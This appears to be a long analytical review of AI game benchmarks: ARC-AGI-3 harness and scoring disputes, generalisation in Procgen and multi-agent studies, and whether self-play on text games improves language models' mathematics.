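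ARC Prize claims that the hidden games "can't be memorized". This is true of the games themselves, apart from a small risk that the semi-private ones leak when a company's servers receive them. But a company could still build thousands of its own grid games with unstated rules and train a model on those, which outsiders would find very hard to detect. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to limit it by testing general-purpose models that haven't been specially prepared for the benchmark, though it largely has to trust that they haven't been.

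The public games have no such protection. Their rules involve no chance, so a fixed list of moves always gives the same result, as it did for the Brute in Atari. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent on all 25 public games by replaying human moves.

Even so, other groups have reported many of their results on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game so far, and use it to plan. They scored 99 per cent with two Claude models. But they reran any game that scored below 80 with the stronger model and kept the better result, which could only raise the score. NVIDIA (2026) used its own agent system to raise Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent, apparently also on the public games. These systems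 show what a model can do with a lot of engineering around it, but results on hidden games are much better evidence that a model can handle an unfamiliar game.

### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games in July 2026, the best official result up to then. OpenAI found this puzzling, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, attributes the low score to the harness, the software between the model and the game.

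The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is about 42 screens at one character per cell.

OpenAI changed two settings that it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and compaction summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same games.

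According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings keeps the comparison fair. It had argued at launch that if each company can adjust the software around its model, the score partly measures the people who made the adjustments, and that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need such help.

The foundation also had evidence that custom harnesses can fail on new games. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in a version of tr87, but the model scored 0 in bp35 with or without it. The foundation concludes that success with a custom harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. These two results support this less than they seem to, because tr87 was not one of the three target games, so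 the harness may have carried over to it, and only two of 14 people finished bp35.

The objection to handmade strategies also doesn't apply very well to OpenAI's two settings, which contain no advice about puzzles and only let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

### The same model at 62.7 and 99.9 per cent

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two setups. The Standard harness carries forward whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to summarise long conversations.

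| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
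| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

Oddly, scores in the Standard column were twice as high with no reasoning as with low effort. This may be because a model with private reasoning turned off thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model on low effort thinks in private, which the harness doesn't keep. If so, the Standard score depends heavily on where a model writes its reasoning.

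The fair comparison between Astra and Sol is 62.7 per cent with 7.8, as TNW notes. Many reports instead used Astra's score of 99.9, which came from a different harness than Sol's 7.8. The fair comparison still shows a very large improvement in about two months, and the harness can't explain it. Astra scored 62.7 on the harder hidden games without its stored reasoning, while Sol scored only 38.3 on the easier public games with stored reasoning. The harness had obscured how much the model itself had improved.

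### October to December

By early December, several other models had come close to a perfect score. The table lists the Provider Adapter scores from ARC Prize's *Results* beside the Standard scores reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Date of adapter result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
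| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

Gemini 4 Carbon reached 99.1 per cent on 10 November. With the adapter, the benchmark is saturated for the leading models, so a two-point difference between them means little. Smaller models still score near the bottom, with Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8 per cent, so the games can still be used to detect when a smaller model learns to play them.

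The Standard harness separates the leaders clearly but ranks them differently than the adapter does. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the Standard harness and loses by two with the adapter. Since all three models can discover nearly all the rules when they retain their own reasoning, the Standard score now seems to measure mainly how well a model makes up for losing it by writing good notes. A common harness is a fair way to compare models on this real skill, but it isn't the skill the games were designed to test.

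The adapter is better for comparing agents with people. The human testers had no notepad or code, but they could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize now reports both scores, which seems right as long as people who quote them say which one they mean.

The Kaggle competition shows how much software can add to a model that anyone can download. Entries had to run without internet access. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that ran a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on one graphics card for nine hours. They tested ideas about a game in short bursts of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. The agents scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent, while the best entry in a small preview contest in 2025 had scored 12.58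 per cent. These systems were built for ARC-AGI-3, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's.

Language models took about five years to do well on the first ARC-AGI benchmark and about six months to do well on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### As efficient as a person?

Astra at maximum effort with the adapter took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that a model might finish the games but would need many more moves than a person to understand them. It describes an almost binary pattern in which a model makes no progress until it understands a game, and then plays about as efficiently as people.

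The score measures efficiency by counting actions, so it leaves out the money and time an agent spends. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The human testers cost about $13 per attempt, plus $5 for each game they finished. They also had to fit their thinking into a 90-minute session, while the score doesn't penalize an agent for thinking as long as it likes between moves. Counting actions is a sensible measure where each action is risky or expensive, as in a laboratory experiment, but less sensible where thinking costs more than acting.

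### Separating discovery from planning

An agent can score low on ARC-AGI-3 because it didn't find the rules or because it found them and planned badly, and the score doesn't show which. In *DiG-bench*, giving Gemini the rules raised its wins from 18 of 70 games to 69, so its main difficulty was discovering them. ARC-AGI-3 would be more informative about weak models if it also had a version with the rules written out.

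A third possibility is that the model can't make sense of the grid. To test this, *DiG-bench* introduced five new games that follow the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible but use short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules. It had scored 0.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 itself at launch.

This seems to conflict with the foundation's view that reading the grid isn't what holds models back. The foundation bases that view on Opus 4.6, which solved tr87 through the ordinary interface once it had a good harness. Memory may explain both results. A short string takes up far less of a model's history than a grid of 4,096 cells, so the text versions would have helped models remember earlier moves as well as see what was going on. The comparison is also rough, because five games is a small sample, the hidden games are harder than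 the public ones, and some of the original puzzles are spatial in a way that text can't copy.

### What these games leave out

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent does the first time it plays a game, while Learn2Play Bench, from October 2026, measures how well it learns from repeated play. An agent could do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by finding the rules quickly but repeating the same mistakes in every later game.

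ARC-AGI-3 also doesn't test quick reactions, because the game doesn't advance until the player acts. GameWorld similarly pauses its video games until the model responds. Pausing is fairer to slow models and keeps the focus on their decisions, but a high score doesn't show that a model could play at normal speed.

ARC-AGI-3's largest omission is other players. The guards in the maze follow fixed rules, so an agent that has worked out those rules can predict them perfectly. The agent never has to bluff, act unpredictably, or learn a partner's habits. An agent with a perfect score could still be easy to exploit at poker and a poor partner in Hanabi.

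## Training on many games or with many partners

Agents mostly learn to handle the kinds of variety they find in training, so more puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prepare them for other players. More levels of one game can teach an agent to play on new maps under the same rules. More partners or opponents can teach it to respond to players with unfamiliar habits. More games can teach it skills that several games share, such as tracking a changing position or weighing a risk, and those skills might also help with tasks that aren't games.

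### How many levels an agent needs

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea behind CoinRun to a set of 16 small video games called Procgen. The generated levels vary in layout, graphics and where objects appear.

For each game, agents trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and were then tested on new ones. Agents with small training sets nearly always did much better on the levels they had practised than on the new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

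In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels. This is unusual because a larger training set is normally harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the range of levels acts as a curriculum, so that what an agent learns on one level helps it with others.

The researchers also imitated the way agents train on Atari, where each game follows the same course every time. Agents started every attempt on the first level and had to complete each level to reach the next, always in the same order. They became competent at the first several levels of most games. When the researchers shuffled the order of the levels, scores fell so far that the agents seemed to have learned almost nothing general about the games. The StarCraft benchmark SMACv2 addresses the same weakness by randomizing the armies.

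The number of levels needed also depends on the learner. Larger neural networks generalised better, and a small network common in Atari research learned almost nothing. Since one training run on one game took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, Cobbe and colleagues recommend a standard test with 500 training levels per game, few enough to leave a generalisation gap that better methods could close.

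### Levels and partners in four games

Procgen's games have one player, so they can't show how variety in levels compares with variety in partners. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, studied both in four games with different payoffs:

- HarvestPatch is a mixed-motive game in which six players pick apples. Apples grow back faster when others remain nearby, and never grow back in an empty patch.
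- In Traffic Navigation, eight players travel to separate destinations and lose a point whenever they collide.
- Overcooked is the two-player cooking game, here with tomato soup and a limited view of the kitchen.
- In Capture the Flag, two teams of two try to steal each other's flag.

In the first experiment, agents trained only with copies of themselves on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels. The researchers ran each setting ten times (nine in Capture the Flag) and tested the agents on 100 new levels. They measured the generalisation gap, the difference between scores on training levels and on new ones. They also mixed agents from different runs, for example by placing one HarvestPatch agent trained on a single level among five trained on 10,000.

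The second experiment varied population size instead, training agents in groups of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and also 16 in Capture the Flag, always on a single level. To check that larger groups were more varied, McKee and colleagues introduced a measure called expected action variation. It estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that two agents drawn at random from a population choose different actions in the same situation.

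Training on more levels reduced the generalisation gap in all four games. Even ten levels reduced it a lot, and with about 1,000 it was close to zero. But an agent that trained on many levels was sometimes worse on a level it had practised, as the Elo ratings for Capture the Flag show.

| Training levels | Rating on a training level | Rating on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
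| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

Based on these ratings, a team trained on 100 levels had about a two-in-three chance of beating a team trained on 10,000 when they played on the training level. On new levels, the team trained on 10,000 was more likely to win.

In HarvestPatch, the highest rewards went to agents that had trained on one level and then joined a group that had trained on 10,000. The lowest went to agents with the opposite combination. In a mixed-motive game, then, an agent can benefit from training that only the rest of its group received. Perhaps the groups trained on 10,000 levels left enough apples for more to grow back, and the newcomer ate them, but McKee and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

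Larger populations had more varied behaviour in all four games, but the variety improved results in only two of them. In Capture the Flag, the rating rose from 751 for a single agent to 936 for a population of two and 1,123 for eight. Doubling the population to 16 added only 22 points. A population can also keep training in a competitive game from cycling, which may explain part of the gain in Capture the Flag.

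| Game | More levels: results on new levels | More levels: results on a training level | Larger population |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | better overall, but an agent's reward depended heavily on its group | also depended heavily on the group | no effect |
| Traffic Navigation | better | no effect | no effect |
| Overcooked | better | best at 100 to 1,000 levels | better |
| Capture the Flag | better | best at 100 levels | better |

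The comparison between levels and partners is uneven. All the population runs used one level for both training and testing, so they didn't test whether varied partners help on new maps. Each agent also received the same amount of training regardless of population size, so a population of eight took about eight times as much training in total as a single agent. The measure of variety is also limited, because two agents can choose different actions that lead to the same result.

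### Can new kitchens replace new partners?

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained each agent only with a copy of itself, but kept changing the environment. They first tried this on a small grid, where a red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. If the grid stays fixed, one pair may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another pair learns the reverse. A red agent from the first pair and a blue agent from the second will then go to the same square.

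If the agents and squares start in random places, the rule "red goes up" no longer works, and each agent has to watch where its partner is going. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with new partners on the fixed grid, which the researchers had left out of training. Perfect play would have scored 0.955.

For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that can produce about 10^17 solvable kitchens. They excluded the five standard layouts from training and compared their agents with agents that had trained on those layouts one at a time. The comparison agents used one of three methods: ordinary self-play; fictitious co-play, which uses a population of partners; or E3T, which makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict the partner's actions. Every method had 3 billion training steps.

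On the five standard layouts, agents trained in many other kitchens did better with new partners than agents trained on those layouts. In another 100 new kitchens, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero. Extra training on one layout raised the many-kitchen agents' scores there but made them worse in new kitchens. McKee's agents faced a similar trade-off between skill on one map and skill on others.

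The results with people were more mixed. Eighty participants played in two of the standard kitchens. Agents from the many-kitchen method outscored agents trained with fictitious co-play, but E3T agents, which had practised in those kitchens, scored higher still. Participants still rated the many-kitchen agents as more adaptable and less frustrating, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that getting out of people's way and adapting to people who were playing badly may have lowered these agents' scores.

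Gessler and colleagues found that most failures with new partners in Overcooked's standard kitchens come from unfamiliar situations. An agent trained in a huge number of kitchens has encountered far more situations, so training on varied kitchens should work well in Overcooked. Success there doesn't show that varied environments can always replace varied partners.

Random starting positions remove a convention only if it depends on the positions. In Hanabi, self-play agents see an enormous variety of deals, but agents from different training runs still play very poorly together because each run develops its own code for hints, which works with any deal.

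The better choice therefore depends on what will change after training. For a single known kitchen with unknown human partners, E3T had the best score. For unknown kitchens, training on one layout did not help, however varied the partners were. In their one attempt to vary both, Jha and colleagues added E3T's partly random partner to the many-kitchen method, and its average score on the standard layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. The combined method had received only half as much reward by the same point in training, and they think it needed a larger network and more time. Melting Pot's tests, which vary both maps and background players, would suit a longer comparison.

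### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

Researchers can use large language models to test whether games teach anything useful outside games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (played with a three-card deck) and Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade resources they value differently. The model reasons in writing before each move and learns only from the result, scored as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

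One side of a game often has an advantage, so the method keeps a running average b of the results for each role in each game. It then learns from the difference between the result R and that average:

A = R − b

If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages a score of 0.4, subtracting that average makes a win count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell.

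Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems and two sets of harder knowledge questions. They compared self-play with imitation of 25,000 games played by a larger model. The figures are average percentages over the eight tests.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
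| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gain in mathematics and science from these simple games was much smaller than ten points when Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, ran the official SPIRAL code on Qwen3-4B-Base. By their figures, the average over the same eight tests rose from 33.1 before training to 37.5 after it. Half of that gain came from Minerva Math alone. The score on AMC-23, a set of 40 competition problems, fell from 50 to 45 per cent, a difference of only two answers.

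In the original study, training against random moves made performance collapse. Training against a fixed model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, improved performance at first, but the gains then levelled off. The learner's win rate against Gemini rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, while a self-play learner won 51 to 52 per cent of games against a recent version of itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that self-play works better because the opponent keeps improving.

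### Did different games teach different skills?

Liu and colleagues chose tic-tac-toe for spatial reasoning, Kuhn poker for probability and negotiation for strategy. To see whether the skills were distinct, they trained a specialist on each game and tested it on three new ones: Snake, a spatial game; Pig Dice, which is about when to stop rolling; and Truth and Deception, which is about misleading another player. The specialists played one another and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

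| Specialist's training game | Snake: other specialists | Snake: Gemini | Pig Dice: other specialists | Pig Dice: Gemini | Truth and Deception: other specialists | Truth and Deception: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 56.0% | 28.1% | 56.7% | 97.6% | 48.7% | 79.9% |
| Kuhn poker | 42.5% | 27.7% | 91.7% | 98.8% | 45.4% | 81.6% |
| Negotiation | 41.0% | 26.4% | 1.1% | 98.6% | 55.8% | 82.8% |

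Each specialist won most often at the game that matched its training when the specialists played one another, but they all did almost equally well against Gemini. In Pig Dice, the negotiation specialist lost nearly every game to the other two specialists and won nearly every game against Gemini, so the evidence for distinct skills depends heavily on the opponent.

The mathematics results suggest that models learned much the same thing from each game. For Qwen3-4B-Base, training on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4, compared with 44.5 for all three games. Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern with their version of the method, which gives more weight to games in which GPT-4 judges the reasoning to be abstract and well developed. Averages from their figures for nine tests rose from 36.9 before training to between 44.6 and 45.9 after training on a single game, and to 47.2 after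 training on all three. Training on any one game produced most of the gain from training on all three.

### What would count as transfer

A higher mathematics score after game training doesn't by itself show that a skill carried over from the game. To show this, models trained on games should also outperform models given an equal amount of other training with the same answer format. The comparison should use problems unlike the games, and the result should hold for several kinds of model.

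One alternative explanation is that the models learned to follow the instructions for answering. In the *Stratagem* experiments, the prompts for both the games and the mathematics problems include instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. A base model, not trained to follow instructions, could gain many points just by doing this reliably. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini, fewer than a player choosing moves at random would win. The last two models in the SPIRAL table had already received further training, and their smaller gains fit this explanation. DeepSeek's model may also have gained less because it had less room to improve, but the Llama model had plenty of room.

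Another possibility is that almost any reward strengthens useful habits the model already has. The collapse against random opponents makes this less likely. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 look for patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. The model used similar methods in games and mathematics, but this doesn't show that it learned them from the games.

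*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used better controls. A language model wrote 26 new games based on the three in SPIRAL. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then played these games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. For comparison, other copies of the smaller models imitated Qwen3-32B on the same amount of text from SPIRAL's games, or from logic, tracking and mathematics problems. The table gives average scores on 13 tests.

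| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| Generated games, moves only, without the teacher's reasoning | 28.8 | 8.4 |
| SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Problems that aren't games | 60.8 | 53.7 |
| Generated games | 62.5 | 47.9 |
| Generated games, then self-play | 64.9 | 48.8 |

The Qwen model gained 17 points from imitating the teacher on the generated games and about 15 from imitating it on other material. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from copying a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the subject. The remaining two points are better evidence that the games themselves help, and two other models showed a similar advantage. Mistral, however, learned much more from ordinary problems than from the games.

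The training in the second row taught the models to answer without thinking, so its results don't rule out the answer-format explanation. The self-play stage also has no control in which a model spends the same effort on rewarded problems that aren't games.

The generated games provide some evidence that a game's content matters. On the Qwen model, their advantage over SPIRAL's games was largest in mathematics, at 6.1 points, while scores for logic and for spatial and tracking problems were slightly lower. Li and colleagues point out that many of the new betting and negotiation games involve arithmetic, such as adding up cards and taking a remainder. Practice with this arithmetic may explain part of the gain in mathematics.

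A language model can also train on written examples drawn from game play instead of playing the games itself. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) turns the decisions of trained search programs into a fixed set of reasoning examples.

### Matching new games to the learner

A generator can produce more games than any agent has time to play, so researchers need a way to choose among them. An agent learns little from games it has already mastered or games that are far too hard. *Autoverse* (Earle and Togelius, 2024) describes a system that changes the rules and maps of small grid games and keeps the games that seem most useful.

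Each rule in Autoverse replaces one pattern of tiles with another. The first game is a maze in which the player earns a point for eating food. The system then makes random changes to the map, the rules and the rewards. One change might turn a wall into food whenever the player pushes it, so that the best strategy is to push the walls and eat the food they become.

At first, there is no trained agent to test how hard a game is, so a search program plays it. The system counts how many states the program visits before it finds its best solution. If one game takes 50 states and another takes 5,000, the system is more likely to keep the second and create variations of it. A neural network then learns to imitate the solutions, which gives it a start in games where rewards are too rare to find by chance.

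After that, the agent learns by trial and error while the games keep changing. Ideally, the system would choose games with high regret, meaning a large difference between the best possible score and the agent's score. Nobody knows the best possible score in a newly invented game, so Earle and Togelius instead use the error in the agent's predictions of its score. An agent that expects 10 points and gets 2 has an error of 8, so it probably has something to learn. The error is small in games the agent has mastered, and also in impossible games once it expects to score nothing.

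Earle and Togelius report that this training made agents better and more general. Agents that could read each game's rules averaged 165.9 points on new games, compared with 151.9 for agents that couldn't. They take this difference as a sign that the games really differ, but the spread around each average was about 16 points, so the evidence is weak.

### Many games that are much alike

A large number of generated games may contain little variety. In most of the games that Autoverse evolved for difficulty, most tiles change at every step. A search program rarely reaches the same state twice in such a chaotic game, so it takes longer to find the best solution, and the system therefore favours these games. Their difficulty may have little to do with planning.

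The 10^17 kitchens are also similar to one another, because they use the wall plans of the five standard layouts and all have the same recipe. McKee and colleagues acknowledge this problem with counting levels, since levels can differ in ways that don't matter to an agent.

*GameSmith* has 336 variants of 29 games, all based on three templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards, and trading. About half the variants change only how the game is written down. Some rule changes altered the result of every test game, while others altered only 2 per cent of results. Li and colleagues calculated a diversity score, which roughly counts the distinct kinds of game in a collection. It was 9.1 for their 29 games and 2.5 for SPIRAL's three.

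A stricter check would leave a whole template out of training. If an agent practised only grid and betting games and then improved at trading, it would have learned something general from the variety. Li and colleagues didn't run this test, but they varied the number of games while keeping the amount of training data fixed. The average score on their 13 tests rose from 59.1 with four games to 63.5 with 23. The largest improvement came between four and eight games, as you would expect if later games increasingly resembled those already in the collection.
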